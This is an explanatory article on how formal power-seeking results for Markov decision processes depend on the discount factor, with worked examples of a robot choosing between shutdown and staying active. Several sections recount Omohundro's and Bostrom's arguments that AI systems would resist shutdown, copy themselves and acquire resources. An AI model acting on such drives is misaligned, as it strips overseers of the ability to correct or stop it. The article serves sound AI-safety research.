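# How formal results on power-seeking depend on the discount factor

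## Markov decision processes, discounting and the claim about power

Power-seeking theorems describe which actions are optimal across many possible goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved the best-known of them in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They showed that in many environments, most goals make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open and avoid dead ends such as shutdown. The results use the Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns from numerical rewards. An agent in this model weighs present reward against later reward using a single number, the discount factor γ (gamma). Some of the theorems hold for every value of γ. Others hold only as γ approaches 1, the limit at which reward in the far future counts as much as reward now, and a short-sighted agent may behave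 quite differently.

### States, actions and rewards

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states and, for each state, a set of actions. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, a state would be everything on the screen at one moment. The agent is in one state at a time and chooses an action, which moves it to the next state. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on how the agent got there. In the example below, moves involve no chance. The theorems apply to MDPs with finitely many states in which the agent always knows its current state.

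A simple example is a robot with four states, *start*, *shutdown*, *desk* and *window*. From start, the robot can go either to shutdown or into a room, where it reaches the desk first. From then on, it can stay where it is or move between the desk and the window. If it goes to shutdown, it remains there at every later time step.

A *terminal state* is a state that the agent cannot leave, and shutdown is the usual example. A *1-cycle* is a state in which the agent can choose to remain forever. Shutdown is trivially a 1-cycle, since the robot can only remain there. The desk and the window are also 1-cycles, but they are not terminal, because the robot can leave them. It can therefore pass through either one on its way to a better state, whereas entering a terminal state fixes its entire future.

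A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, and the agent receives that number at every step it spends there. Suppose the reward is 3 at the window, 1 in shutdown, and 0 at the start and the desk. Shutdown can have a reward because the theorems cover the whole range of goals an agent could have, so they allow any state to have any reward. The map of states and moves stays the same while the rewards vary.

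A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state. To score a policy, add up the rewards it collects, multiplying by γ once for every step of delay:

reward now + γ × (reward after 1 step) + γ² × (reward after 2 steps) + …

A policy is optimal if no other policy earns a higher total from any state. With γ = 0.9, going to shutdown earns 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. Crossing the room to the window and staying there earns nothing for the first two terms and then 3 × (0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 24.3. Staying at the desk earns 0. The optimal policy is therefore to enter the room and go to the window.

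If γ is 0.2 and everything else stays the same, shutdown earns 0.25 and the window only 0.15. The window's reward is larger but arrives one step later, and each step of delay cuts a reward to a fifth of its value. The robot now does best by shutting down.

At γ = 0, the robot's actions don't affect its return, because it collects only the reward of its starting state. Claims about short-sighted agents are about values of γ slightly above 0, where the best action leads to the neighbouring state with the highest reward.

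### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

A reward *t* steps away has weight γᵗ, which shrinks exponentially as *t* grows when γ is between 0 and 1.

| Discount factor γ | Weight of a reward 10 steps away | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | 1/(1−γ) | Economist's discount rate r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00098 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 2 steps | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.000027 | 10 steps | 11.1% |
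| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 100 steps | 1.01% |

The fourth column gives a common rule of thumb that an agent looks about 1/(1−γ) steps ahead. It comes from the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ). An agent with γ = 0.9 that collects a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 10, the same as it would get from ten steps without discounting. The rule is loose, though. The first 1/(1−γ) steps carry 75% of the total weight at γ = 0.5 but only about 63% at γ = 0.99, so at high values of γ more than a third of the weight lies beyond those steps. The weight also never reaches zero, so at γ = 0.9 a reward 100 steps away still outweighs an immediate one if it is about 38,000 times as large.

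A discount factor's horizon in real time also depends on the length of each step. At γ = 0.99 the rule of thumb gives 100 steps, which is under two minutes for a robot that acts once a second and a century for a planner that acts once a year.

Economists express the same idea as an interest rate, the *discount rate* r, where γ = 1/(1+r). Someone who demands 5% more in return for waiting one period has γ ≈ 0.952 and a horizon of about 21 periods. The discount factor γ falls as r rises, but Turner and his co-authors call γ itself the "discount rate". A high discount rate therefore describes a patient agent in their papers and an impatient one in an economics textbook.

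At γ = 1 the sum no longer works as a score, since any policy that collects a positive reward forever has an infinite total. The usual substitute is the average reward per step over an endless run. The rewards at any finite number of steps don't affect this average, so the robot's walk past the unrewarded desk doesn't lower its score, even if the walk takes a million steps.

### Describing options before choosing a goal

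The theorems compare what an agent could do in different parts of a map without specifying its reward, so they describe each policy by its *visit distribution*, which doesn't depend on the reward. This is a discounted count of the policy's visits to each state from a given start. A visit now counts 1, a visit after one step counts γ, a visit after two steps counts γ², and so on.

At γ = 0.9, the shutdown policy has a count of 1 for the start and 9 for shutdown. The window policy has 1 for the start, 0.9 for the desk and 8.1 for the window. Both add up to 10, as every visit distribution must at this discount factor. A policy's score is the sum of each state's count times its reward, and 8.1 × 3 is the 24.3 found earlier. At γ = 0.2, the count for shutdown is 0.25 and the count for the window is 0.05. If the desk has no reward, the window's reward must therefore be more than five times shutdown's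 for the window policy to score higher, compared with about 1.1 times at γ = 0.9. In general the ratio is 1/γ, because the agent reaches the window one step later than it would reach shutdown.

A claim about what "most" goals favour also requires a probability distribution over goals. The simplest choice is to make rewards independent and identically distributed (*IID*), which means drawing each state's reward independently from the same distribution, such as a random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown, desk and window then each have a one-in-three chance of having the highest reward, so a robot patient enough to ignore the length of the walk will enter the room for two-thirds of reward functions.

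The IID assumption prevents an easy way of rigging the result. Without it, someone could draw goals from a distribution in which only shutdown is ever rewarded, and every agent would shut down regardless of the map. But the assumption is unrealistic, because rewards for real tasks are far from IID. Neighbouring states tend to have similar value, and designers reward a few outcomes on purpose.

### The dispute over survival drives

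The informal claim about power predates the formal results. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show a number of "drives", meaning tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted". His opening example is a chess-playing robot. He argued that without special precautions it will resist shutdown, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety. The robot would resist shutdown even if its designers gave it only the goal of winning at chess, because it can't win games while switched off.

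In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea the *instrumental convergence thesis*. It holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these are useful for nearly anything. Bostrom paired it with a second thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. The second thesis matters to the argument for danger because, if intelligence brought good goals with it, intelligent machines that all sought resources would be less of a worry.

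Sceptics reply that this attributes human psychology to machines. People and other animals fear death and compete for status because evolution favoured ancestors who did. A reinforcement learning agent has no such ancestry, so it need not have human-like instincts for power. Well-known AI researchers were still debating this publicly in 2019.

The reply is right but misses Omohundro's point. In the story, survival is a means to the chess robot's goal, and the robot has no survival instinct. A sceptic would do better to ask what "a wide range of goals" means. It is easy to write a reward function that makes shutdown optimal, by rewarding the agent only for shutdown. If each side can list goals that support its view, the claim that survival is *generally* useful looks like a matter of taste. Settling it requires a way to count goals, and a definition of power that does not rest on a list of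 things people happen to find useful.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had made an earlier formal attempt. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Turner described their model as having an agent whose utility adds up over separate parts of the universe and which can move resources between them. Such an agent has a use for a region's resources even if it is indifferent to what happens there. But this model includes resources from the start. The MDP version starts with only states and actions, and its measure of power, POWER, is roughly how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions.

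The chess story also contains an assumption about time that neither side had much reason to state. Future games give the robot a reason to resist shutdown only if it gives them weight now. If it gives almost no weight to anything beyond its next move, losing a thousand later games barely lowers its score, and the effort of resisting may lower it more than those games would raise it. An MDP requires this assumption to be explicit, because the optimal policy is undefined until the discount factor γ has a value.

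### From "farsighted agents" to "policies"

Turner was a graduate student at Oregon State University when he came to the question. He told AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, that he had earlier devised a safeguard that penalised an agent for changing its own ability to pursue other, randomly generated goals. In small test worlds, the safeguard kept the agent from doing irreversible things, such as pushing a box into a corner, even though the penalty contained no information about boxes. When he wrote up that work in 2019, he couldn't formally explain why it succeeded. He began working through small MDPs to find an explanation, and realised that the same structure was relevant to instrumental convergence.

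The resulting paper was titled "Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power" in its 2019 and early 2020 versions. The word "farsighted" was accurate, since the theorems covered agents that do not discount the future at all, with IID rewards. The theorems showed that such agents tend to go where they can reach many final states. In a mid-2020 post, *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, Turner called infinite farsightedness "a pretty unrealistic assumption" and gave a symmetry argument that does not need it.

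The four-state robot shows how this works. Shutdown offers one future, in which the robot goes there and remains. The desk offers a future of the same form, and entering the room also lets the robot reach the window. If a reward function makes shutdown strictly the best choice, swapping the rewards of shutdown and the desk makes entering the room strictly best, because the robot can stop at the desk and collect the reward that shutdown used to give. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has a counterpart that favours the room, for any γ above 0. Because some results now hold at every discount factor, the paper's title no longer includes "Farsighted".

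By July 2021, "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" had also dropped the IID assumption from its theorems. It compared each reward function with its rearrangements, which assign the same rewards to different states. The paper appeared later that year at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

The shorter title is a little broader than the paper's contents. The argument that holds for all discount factors requires an exact match between one part of the map and another, which Turner called "a pretty delicate graphical requirement" in the AXRP interview. If the robot must pass through a corridor to get from the start to the desk, and cannot stop there, the match fails because the robot reaches shutdown after one step and the desk after two. The paper's other family of results applies more easily to maps like that, but concerns average reward, the γ = 1 case. The general conclusion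 about avoiding shutdown belongs to this second family.

Some of the results did not fit what people worried about AI already believed. Turner recalled in the same interview that some alignment researchers grew suspicious of the model when told that agents do not tend to seek power under certain narrow conditions. He later changed his own view of the work's relevance. In May 2023 he added a note at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a popular account he had written with Logan Riggs, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected to the role the post gives to reward functions, which he had come to think was a badly unrealistic picture of how reinforcement learning shapes a system.

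## How the optimal policy changes as the discount factor changes

The four-state robot shuts down at γ = 0.2 and goes to the window at γ = 0.9 with the same rewards, so its optimal policy changes somewhere between these values. Turner and colleagues define a *policy shift* as a value of γ at which the set of optimal policies differs from the set for γ just below it. A finite MDP with a fixed reward function has only finitely many shifts, and the optimal policy stays the same between them. It also stays the same after the last shift, which is why the power-seeking theorems can be stated for γ "close enough to 1".

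### A small reward soon or a larger one later

If the robot shuts down, it gets a reward of 1 per step from the first step onwards, for a discounted total of γ + γ² + … = γ/(1−γ). If it walks to the window, it gets 3 per step, but only from the second step onwards, for a discounted total of 3γ²/(1−γ). The totals are equal when 3γ = 1, so shutting down is optimal when γ is below 1/3 and walking to the window is optimal when γ is above it.

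At exactly 1/3, both policies earn 0.5 and both are optimal. Turner and colleagues proved that at every shift, the policies that are optimal just before it and those that are optimal just after it are all optimal.

If the window gives a reward of *w* instead of 3, the optimal policy changes at γ = 1/*w*. With a reward of 100, going to the window is optimal even for a very impatient robot, with γ just above 0.01. With a reward of 1.01, it is optimal only when γ is above about 0.99. If the window's reward is no greater than the reward for shutdown, shutting down is optimal at every γ.

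### Why there are finitely many shifts

The proof starts with a single policy, whose value at a state is the reward there plus γ times its value at the next state. This gives one linear equation per state, and solving the equations together gives each value as a rational function of γ, meaning one polynomial divided by another. The robot's two values, γ/(1−γ) and 3γ²/(1−γ), are simple examples. If moves involve chance, the polynomials get longer but the argument is the same.

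The difference between two rational functions is also a rational function. Its numerator is a polynomial, so the difference is either zero everywhere or zero at finitely many points. Two policies therefore either give the same return from a given state at every γ, or tie at finitely many values of γ, with one policy strictly better between neighbouring ties. For the robot, the difference is γ(3γ−1)/(1−γ), which is zero only at γ = 0 and γ = 1/3.

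Finally, a finite MDP has finitely many policies. The robot has eight, since it has two choices at each of the start, the desk and the window. The list of ties for every pair of policies and every starting state is still finite. No pair of policies changes order between two neighbouring entries on the list, so the set of optimal policies does not change there either.

The list also has a largest entry, which is below 1. Any policy that is optimal at some γ above this entry stays optimal as γ increases towards 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has such a policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, set out the proof in these steps because they thought it was not well known.

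*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (Pitera and Stettner, 2026) points out that the result can fail when there are infinitely many states. For example, suppose an endless corridor gives no reward but has a door at every step. The room behind the first door gives a reward of 1/2 per step forever, the second 2/3, the third 3/4, and so on. Walking on to the next door delays the reward by one step but leads to a slightly better room. Passing the first door is worthwhile if γ is above 3/4, the second if γ is above 8/9, and the third if γ is above 15/16. The optimal policy therefore keeps changing as γ approaches 1, and no single policy is optimal for all γ near 1.

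The proof also assumes that the agent maximises expected reward. Pitera and Stettner study agents that care about risk as well, whose best action can depend on how many steps have passed. There are infinitely many of these time-dependent policies, so comparing them in pairs no longer gives a finite list, but a weaker version of Blackwell's result still holds.

### How often two policies can trade places

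The same argument limits the number of ties. With |S| states, each policy's value is a ratio of polynomials of degree at most |S|, so the difference between two policies' values has a numerator of degree at most 2|S|, with at most 2|S| roots. One root is always at γ = 0, where all policies tie, so there are at most 2|S|−1 ties between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues gave this bound in the December 2020 version of their paper, slightly improving on the 2|S|+1 that they credit to Steven Lippman (1968).

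For the robot, the bound allows a pair of policies to trade places seven times. They bounded the total number of shifts by adding up the bounds for all pairs at all starting states, which gives 84 for the robot. With the rewards above, there is only one shift. They suspected that the bounds were loose in general, and conjectured that two visit distributions trade places at most |S|−1 times and that the total number of shifts grows no faster than |S|².

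*Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) proves that when two policies differ in only one state, a polynomial of degree at most |S|−1 determines which is better. Their ranking can therefore reverse at most |S|−1 times as the discount factor changes. This result bears on the first conjecture but does not prove it for policies that differ in several states.

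The limit could not be much lower, because Grand-Clément and Petrik constructed MDPs in which the better of two policies changes |S|−2 times as γ increases, at any chosen values of γ. The rewards in these MDPs depend on both the state and the action. In their six-state example, the agent can either receive a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, or receive five rewards in sequence before reaching the same end state, which gives no reward. The value of the second option is a polynomial in γ whose coefficients are the five rewards. Setting them to about 0.9, 1.04, −3.65, 5.21 and −2.60 makes the two options tie at γ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The immediate reward is then the better choice below 0.2, between 0.4 and 0.6, and above 0.8.

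So greater patience need not move an agent steadily in one direction. An agent with this goal stops early at γ = 0.1, carries on at 0.3, and stops early again at 0.5. But the options differ in value by at most about 0.004 between γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.8, and the reversals require later rewards to alternate between good and bad. The example shows that repeated reversals are possible, but gives no reason to think they are common.

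### Which maps allow a shift

On some maps, the optimal policy is the same at every discount factor, whatever the rewards. If the robot's map had no window, the robot would choose between staying in shutdown forever and staying at the desk forever. Both options start after one step, so the one with the higher reward is better at every γ.

Turner and colleagues found the exact condition for maps without chance. Call the states that an agent can reach in one step from a given state its children. Some reward function makes the optimal action at a state *s* depend on γ if and only if *s* has two children A and B, B has a child C that is not a child of A, and at least one of the following is true:

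- C is not a child of *s*.
- The agent cannot stay at A, and cannot go from A to B in one step.

The robot meets the condition in the first way. A is shutdown, B is the desk and C is the window, which the robot can reach from the desk but not directly from the start. So a fork is enough to meet the condition if one branch leads to a place that can't be reached in one step from either the fork or the other branch. Most maps that contain choices have a fork like that.

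The optimal policy can also change when the agent cannot keep receiving the larger reward. Suppose A gives a reward of 1 for a single step and then leads to a state with no reward, while B gives 0.6 per step forever. The agent can stay at B, so B and C are the same state here. Going to A is worth γ and going to B is worth 0.6γ/(1−γ), so the optimal policy switches from A to B as γ rises past 0.4.

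The condition means that the map allows delayed gratification, so that under some choice of rewards the agent can take less now to get more later. If no state offers such a choice, the greedy policy of always moving to the next state with the highest reward is optimal at every γ. For maps with random transitions, the December 2020 version has only a conjecture that some form of the condition still holds.

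### Blackwell-optimal and average-optimal policies

Two definitions of the best policy are common for an agent that hardly discounts future reward. A policy is *Blackwell-optimal* if it is optimal at every γ sufficiently close to 1. It is *average-optimal* if no other policy has a higher long-run average reward per step, from any starting state.

Suppose shutdown and the window both have reward 1, and the start and the desk have reward 0. Going to shutdown and going to the window both give a long-run average reward of 1, so both are average-optimal. But the agent reaches shutdown one step earlier. The discounted return is γ/(1−γ) for shutdown and γ²/(1−γ) for the window, which is smaller at every γ between 0 and 1, so only going to shutdown is Blackwell-optimal.

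That example needs two rewards to be exactly equal, which almost never happens if rewards come from a continuous distribution. But the two definitions can also differ when no two rewards are equal. If we add a shelf to the map, the robot can reach the window through either the desk or the shelf. If the window has the highest reward, both routes end there and have the same average reward. A Blackwell-optimal policy takes the route whose intermediate state has the higher reward, while an average-optimal policy may take either.

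Every Blackwell-optimal policy is average-optimal, but the reverse is false. A policy's discounted total, multiplied by 1−γ, approaches its average reward as γ approaches 1. So once γ is close enough to 1, a policy with a lower average also has a lower discounted total. A theorem about average reward therefore constrains where an agent ends up, including whether it ends up in shutdown, but not how it gets there.

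In 1969 Arthur Veinott defined a series of criteria that runs from average reward to Blackwell optimality. The second criterion breaks ties in average reward by comparing what policies gain or lose relative to that average, and each later criterion breaks the ties that remain. With |S| states, at most |S| criteria are needed to reach Blackwell optimality. For deterministic maps, Allamigeon and colleagues showed that far fewer are enough when |S| is large. The number is roughly proportional to the square root of |S| if the size of the rewards is fixed.

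### No discount factor is high enough for every reward function

For each reward function, the last shift happens at some γ below 1, but no single γ below 1 is past the last shift for every reward function. Turner and colleagues give an example that fits the robot's map. Suppose the window gives a reward of 1, the start and the desk give 0, and shutdown gives some amount *x* between 0 and 1. Shutdown is then worth *x*γ/(1−γ) and the window γ²/(1−γ), so the optimal policy shifts from shutdown to the window at γ = *x*. For any γ below 1, we can choose *x* between γ and 1, so that an agent with that γ shuts down but one with a discount factor above *x* goes to the window. For example, if *x* = 0.995, an agent with γ = 0.99 still shuts down.

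Such reward functions become rare as γ approaches 1. Suppose the rewards of shutdown, desk and window are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The robot's optimal policy at a given γ differs from its Blackwell-optimal policy only if the window has the highest reward, the desk has the lowest, and shutdown's reward is so close to the window's that one step of delay reverses their order. The probability of this is (1−γ)/6, which is 1.7% at γ = 0.9 and 0.17% at γ = 0.99. On this small map, a result about "most" reward functions in the limit is therefore a good guide at ordinary discount factors, although some reward functions are exceptions at any γ below 1. Larger maps can have longer delays, so the optimal policy for a given reward function may keep changing until γ is much closer to 1.

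Any policy that is optimal for a patient agent can also be optimal for an impatient one, under a different reward function. Turner and colleagues proved this by keeping each state's optimal value fixed and calculating the rewards that would produce it at another γ. In the original example, with rewards of 3 at the window and 1 in shutdown, the optimal values at γ = 0.9 are 24.3 at the start, 10 in shutdown, 27 at the desk and 30 at the window. To have the same values at γ = 0.2, the rewards must be 18.9, 8, 21 and 24 respectively. With these rewards, a robot with γ = 0.2 also walks to the window. The desk's value originally came from the window beyond it, but an impatient robot must receive most of that value at the desk itself. Changing γ therefore changes which reward functions make each policy optimal, without removing any policy from the set that could be optimal.

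### Testing whether a policy is Blackwell-optimal

Grand-Clément and Petrik warn that solving an MDP at one high discount factor may not give a Blackwell-optimal policy, and that researchers often overlooked this in earlier papers. In their example, an agent chooses once between three options, each of which eventually leads to a state with zero reward. The first option gives a reward of 1 immediately. The second gives rewards of 0, 6 and −8, in that order. The third gives 0, 8/3 and −16/9.

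| Discount factor γ | First option | Second option | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| 0.375 | 1 | 1.13 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −1.08 | 0.96 |

The first option is optimal when γ is below 1/4, the second is better between 1/4 and 1/2, and the first is optimal again from 1/2 onwards, which makes it Blackwell-optimal. At exactly 3/4 the third option ties with the first, so a program that solves the problem at γ = 3/4 might return the third option, which is optimal at no other discount factor. Grand-Clément and Petrik describe such a policy as neither Blackwell-optimal nor average-optimal, but in their example the third option is average-optimal, because all three options end with zero reward forever and so have the same average.

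They define the *Blackwell discount factor* as the lowest value above which the optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. Here it is 3/4, although the Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal from γ = 1/2 upward. For the original robot it is 1/3. Given this number, or any upper bound on it, one can find a Blackwell-optimal policy by solving the MDP once at a higher γ. Without such a bound, solving at a high γ does not guarantee a Blackwell-optimal policy. In the construction where two policies repeatedly alternate as the better one, the ties can be at any discount factors, so a policy can be the only optimal one at γ = 0.9999 and still be worse than the other at 0.99999.

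### Bounds on the threshold

A general bound on the Blackwell discount factor is possible only if the rewards and probabilities cannot be arbitrary real numbers. Otherwise, a window with a slightly higher reward than shutdown can make the last shift in the optimal policy occur at a discount factor arbitrarily close to 1. If every reward is a whole number from 0 to 3, different rewards differ by at least 1, and the robot's last shift is never above 2/3.

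Grand-Clément and Petrik turned this idea into a bound for all finite MDPs whose rewards and probabilities are fractions with a common denominator. Once the fractions are cleared, the last tie between two policies occurs at a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients, and γ = 1 is another root. A theorem from number theory gives a minimum distance between two different roots of such a polynomial, so the last tie must be at least that far below 1. This distance can be extremely small. For the robot, with rewards up to 3, the bound is about 3 × 10⁻³² below 1, although the true threshold is 1/3.

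Allamigeon and colleagues improved on this in October 2026. They used the fact that a policy is optimal if no change at a single state improves it, so it is enough to compare policies that differ in one state. This roughly halves the degree of the polynomials. They also wrote the polynomials in terms of the discount rate r, which is 0 when γ is 1, because there is a simple and fairly sharp bound on how close a positive root can be to 0. If W is the largest reward in absolute value and M is the common denominator of the probabilities, the discount rate at the threshold is at least

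1 / (4 × W × M^(|S|−1) × B),

where B is the largest number of ways to choose a group of any one size from |S|+1 objects. For the robot, W is 3, M is 1 and B is 10. The discount rate at its threshold is therefore at least 1/120, which means that the Blackwell discount factor is at most 0.992. This bound holds for every four-state map without chance whose rewards are whole numbers between −3 and 3, so it is naturally well above the robot's own threshold. Their results also cover two-player games in which each state belongs to one of the players.

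Some MDPs do have thresholds very close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues give an example in which an agent can stay at the bottom of a climb for a reward of 0, or accept a negative reward to attempt the climb. An attempt succeeds only if several unlikely moves succeed in a row, and any failure sends the agent back to the bottom. The top gives a reward of 1 per step forever. If an attempt has a reward of −1 and needs five successful moves, each with a probability of one in ten, the agent needs about 100,000 attempts on average, and trying is worthwhile only if γ is above roughly 0.99999. An agent with γ = 0.9999 looks about 10,000 steps ahead, yet its optimal policy in this six-state MDP is to stay at the bottom.

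When transitions are deterministic, thresholds this extreme require many more states or much larger rewards. Uri Zwick and Mike Paterson showed in 1996 that in deterministic games, an agent's optimal policy is also average-optimal whenever 1/(1−γ) exceeds 8 × W × |S|³. Blackwell optimality can require a much larger value of 1/(1−γ). Allamigeon and colleagues constructed deterministic MDPs in which the required value grows faster than any fixed power of |S|, although they could not determine exactly how fast it grows in the worst case. Above Zwick and Paterson's bound, the optimal policy can still change, but only between policies with the same long-run average reward, so the change affects only the rewards the agent collects along the way.

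## Short-sighted agents: where the tendency vanishes or reverses

As γ falls towards 0, an optimal agent becomes greedy and moves to whichever neighbouring state has the highest reward. Turner and colleagues use this limit to define what an agent does at γ = 0. If rewards are IID, each neighbouring state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the layout of the states doesn't make one choice more likely than another.

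In the four-state robot example, the tendency fades as γ falls. Suppose each reward is a random number between 0 and 1. If the robot shuts down, its discounted average reward per step is the shutdown reward. If it enters the room, the average is the desk's reward plus, when the window's reward is higher, γ times the difference. That difference averages 1/6, counting it as 0 when the window's reward is lower, so the room is worth 1/2 + γ/6 on average. Since a random number between 0 and 1 falls below *x* with probability *x*, 1/2 + γ/6 is also the probability that the room is worth more than shutdown.

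This probability approaches two-thirds as γ approaches 1, and is 58% at γ = 0.5, 52% at γ = 0.1 and 50.2% at γ = 0.01. By the symmetry argument, the room stays the more likely choice at every γ above 0, but for a very short-sighted robot the advantage is too small to matter.

### No instrumental convergence at γ = 0

In the June 2020 version of their paper, Turner and colleagues proved three general results about this. They assumed maps without chance and IID rewards from a continuous distribution. In that version, *instrumental convergence* exists at a state when the possible next states have unequal chances of being the optimal choice. The results are:

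- At γ = 0, there is no instrumental convergence anywhere.
- On a map where no reward function can produce a policy shift, there is none at any γ.
- Instrumental convergence exists at a state, or somewhere downstream of it, exactly when some visit distribution from that state has a probability of being optimal that varies with γ.

The first result, which also appears in the summary of *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, holds because a short-sighted agent can gain little by waiting. Suppose one next state has a reward higher than another's by δ. Choosing the lower reward is better only if later rewards make up the difference. At best, the agent gets 1 instead of 0 at every later step, a discounted gain of γ/(1−γ). So the agent takes the higher immediate reward whenever δ is above γ/(1−γ).

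At γ = 0.01 this limit is about 0.0101, and two uniform random rewards differ by less than that 2% of the time. So if the agent has two possible next states, each must be optimal for between 49% and 51% of reward functions, even if one leads to a dead end and the other to a million further states. At γ = 0.1 the range widens to between 39.5% and 60.5%. At γ = 0.5 and above, the argument no longer restricts the range.

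The third result builds on the first. The odds are even at γ = 0, so if they are uneven at some higher γ, they must have changed. Conversely, if some probability varies with γ, at least one choice along the way must have uneven odds at some γ. The robot's probability of 1/2 + γ/6 is an example. Without the window, no policy shift is possible and the odds are even at every γ.

An agent can be unlikely to shut down even without instrumental convergence. If shutdown is one of ten possible next states, a greedy agent with IID rewards chooses it for only one reward function in ten. This fraction depends on the number of possible next states, not on what the agent could reach after them. In the original map, shutdown is one of two possible next states, so the agent chooses it for half of the reward functions.

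A low discount factor is also different from limited foresight. A chess program that can search only five moves ahead may still value a win fifty moves away as much as an immediate one. Its search doesn't reach that win, so keeping its pieces mobile is a useful substitute for a plan. An agent with a low γ may predict the win but give it almost no weight. The results at γ = 0 are about this second kind of agent.

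### Two terminal states soon or three later

On some maps, impatience reverses the tendency. Turner and colleagues compare state A, where the agent must pass through a corridor before choosing among three terminal states, with state B, where it can immediately choose between two. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the best of two averages 2/3 and the best of three averages 3/4.

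At B, the agent gets the best of two from the next step onwards, so B's POWER, its average best reward per step after the present one, is 2/3 at every γ. At A, the agent first gets the corridor's reward, which averages 1/2, and only then the best of three. In the discounted average, the corridor's reward has a weight of 1−γ and all later rewards together have a weight of γ, so

POWER of A = (1−γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4.

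This equals 2/3 at γ = 2/3. Below that value B has more POWER, and above it A has more.

POWER measures how well placed an agent is, but it doesn't determine which state the agent would choose. Suppose the agent can move to either A or B. The probabilities in the last column below are a new calculation for this choice and do not come from the paper.

| Discount factor γ | POWER of A (three later) | POWER of B (two soon) | Probability that going to A is optimal |
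|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | about 1/2 − γ/6 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 48.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 46.1% |
| 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 48.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 55.8% |
| limit of 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 60% |

The 60% figure is the easiest to check. As γ approaches 1, only the terminal states matter. Each of the five is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them lie beyond A.

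For small γ, the agent usually goes to whichever of A and B has the higher reward, and later rewards matter only when those two are close. The difference between two uniform random rewards has a probability density of 1 at zero, so a small bonus to one side raises the probability of choosing that side by about the size of the bonus. The next reward averages 1/2 on A's side, where the agent enters the corridor, and 2/3 on B's side, where it takes the better of two. To first order in γ, A's average bonus is therefore −γ/6, and the agent chooses A with probability 1/2 − γ/6. The number of terminal states beyond the corridor doesn't appear in this term, so increasing it from three to three thousand would barely change the choice of a very short-sighted agent.

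A is optimal for more than half of reward functions only when γ is above about 0.72, slightly higher than the 2/3 at which the POWER values cross. Between 2/3 and 0.72, A has more POWER but B is optimal for most reward functions, so the two measures need not agree. The reversal in optimality is also modest, since A's share of reward functions never falls below about 46%, compared with 60% as γ approaches 1.

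This does not contradict the results that hold at every discount factor, because the corridor's delay breaks the exact match that they require.

The reversal can also occur at high discount factors. If the corridor takes 10 steps instead of one, A has less POWER than B until γ reaches about 0.96, and if it takes 100 steps, until about 0.996. An agent with γ = 0.99 is short-sighted on the 100-step map. With the original one-step corridor, adding more terminal states beyond it lowers the crossing point, but never below γ = 1/3. Even if A led to a certain reward of 1 after the corridor, its POWER would be (1+γ)/2, which is less than B's 2/3 whenever γ is below 1/3.

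### Immediate options and permanent ones

An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. For IID rewards, Turner and colleagues also proved which actions seek the most POWER at each extreme of the discount factor. At γ = 0, if nearby transitions are deterministic, the action that seeks the most POWER leads to the state with the most immediate successors. At γ = 1, if the agent can stay where it is, staying put seeks as much POWER as any other action.

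At γ = 0, POWER depends only on the best reward one step ahead. With uniform rewards, a state with *k* successors has a POWER of *k*/(*k*+1). At γ = 1, delay does not reduce the value of rewards, so an agent that stays put can still reach everything it could reach by moving. Moving cannot add to its long-run options and may remove some.

The two theorems can support opposite actions. Suppose a robot is in a hall. It can stay there indefinitely, enter a showroom with five exits that each lead to a different terminal state, or enter a long corridor with 100 terminal states at the far end. It can't return to the hall from either the showroom or the corridor. The hall has three immediate successors, including itself, the showroom has five, and the first stretch of the corridor has one.

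| | POWER at γ = 0 | POWER at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.75 | 0.991 |
| Showroom | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Corridor | 0.50 | 0.990 |

At γ = 0, entering the showroom seeks the most POWER. It increases the robot's immediate choices from three to five, but permanently removes 101 of the 106 states where it could have settled. At γ = 1, staying in the hall seeks the most POWER, and the corridor is a very close second. Someone who saw a short-sighted robot increase its immediate options could wrongly conclude that it would also protect its long-term ones.

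These theorems rank actions by POWER and don't predict which action is optimal. At γ = 0, the greedy robot is equally likely to stay, enter the showroom or enter the corridor, since it compares only the rewards of those three states. A preference for POWER appears when γ is slightly above 0. For two next states with separate futures and uniform rewards, the calculation used for the fork gives a probability of choosing the first of about 1/2 plus γ times that state's advantage in POWER at γ = 0. This produces the −γ/6 at the fork and the +γ/6 for the original robot, where the desk has two successors and shutdown has one.

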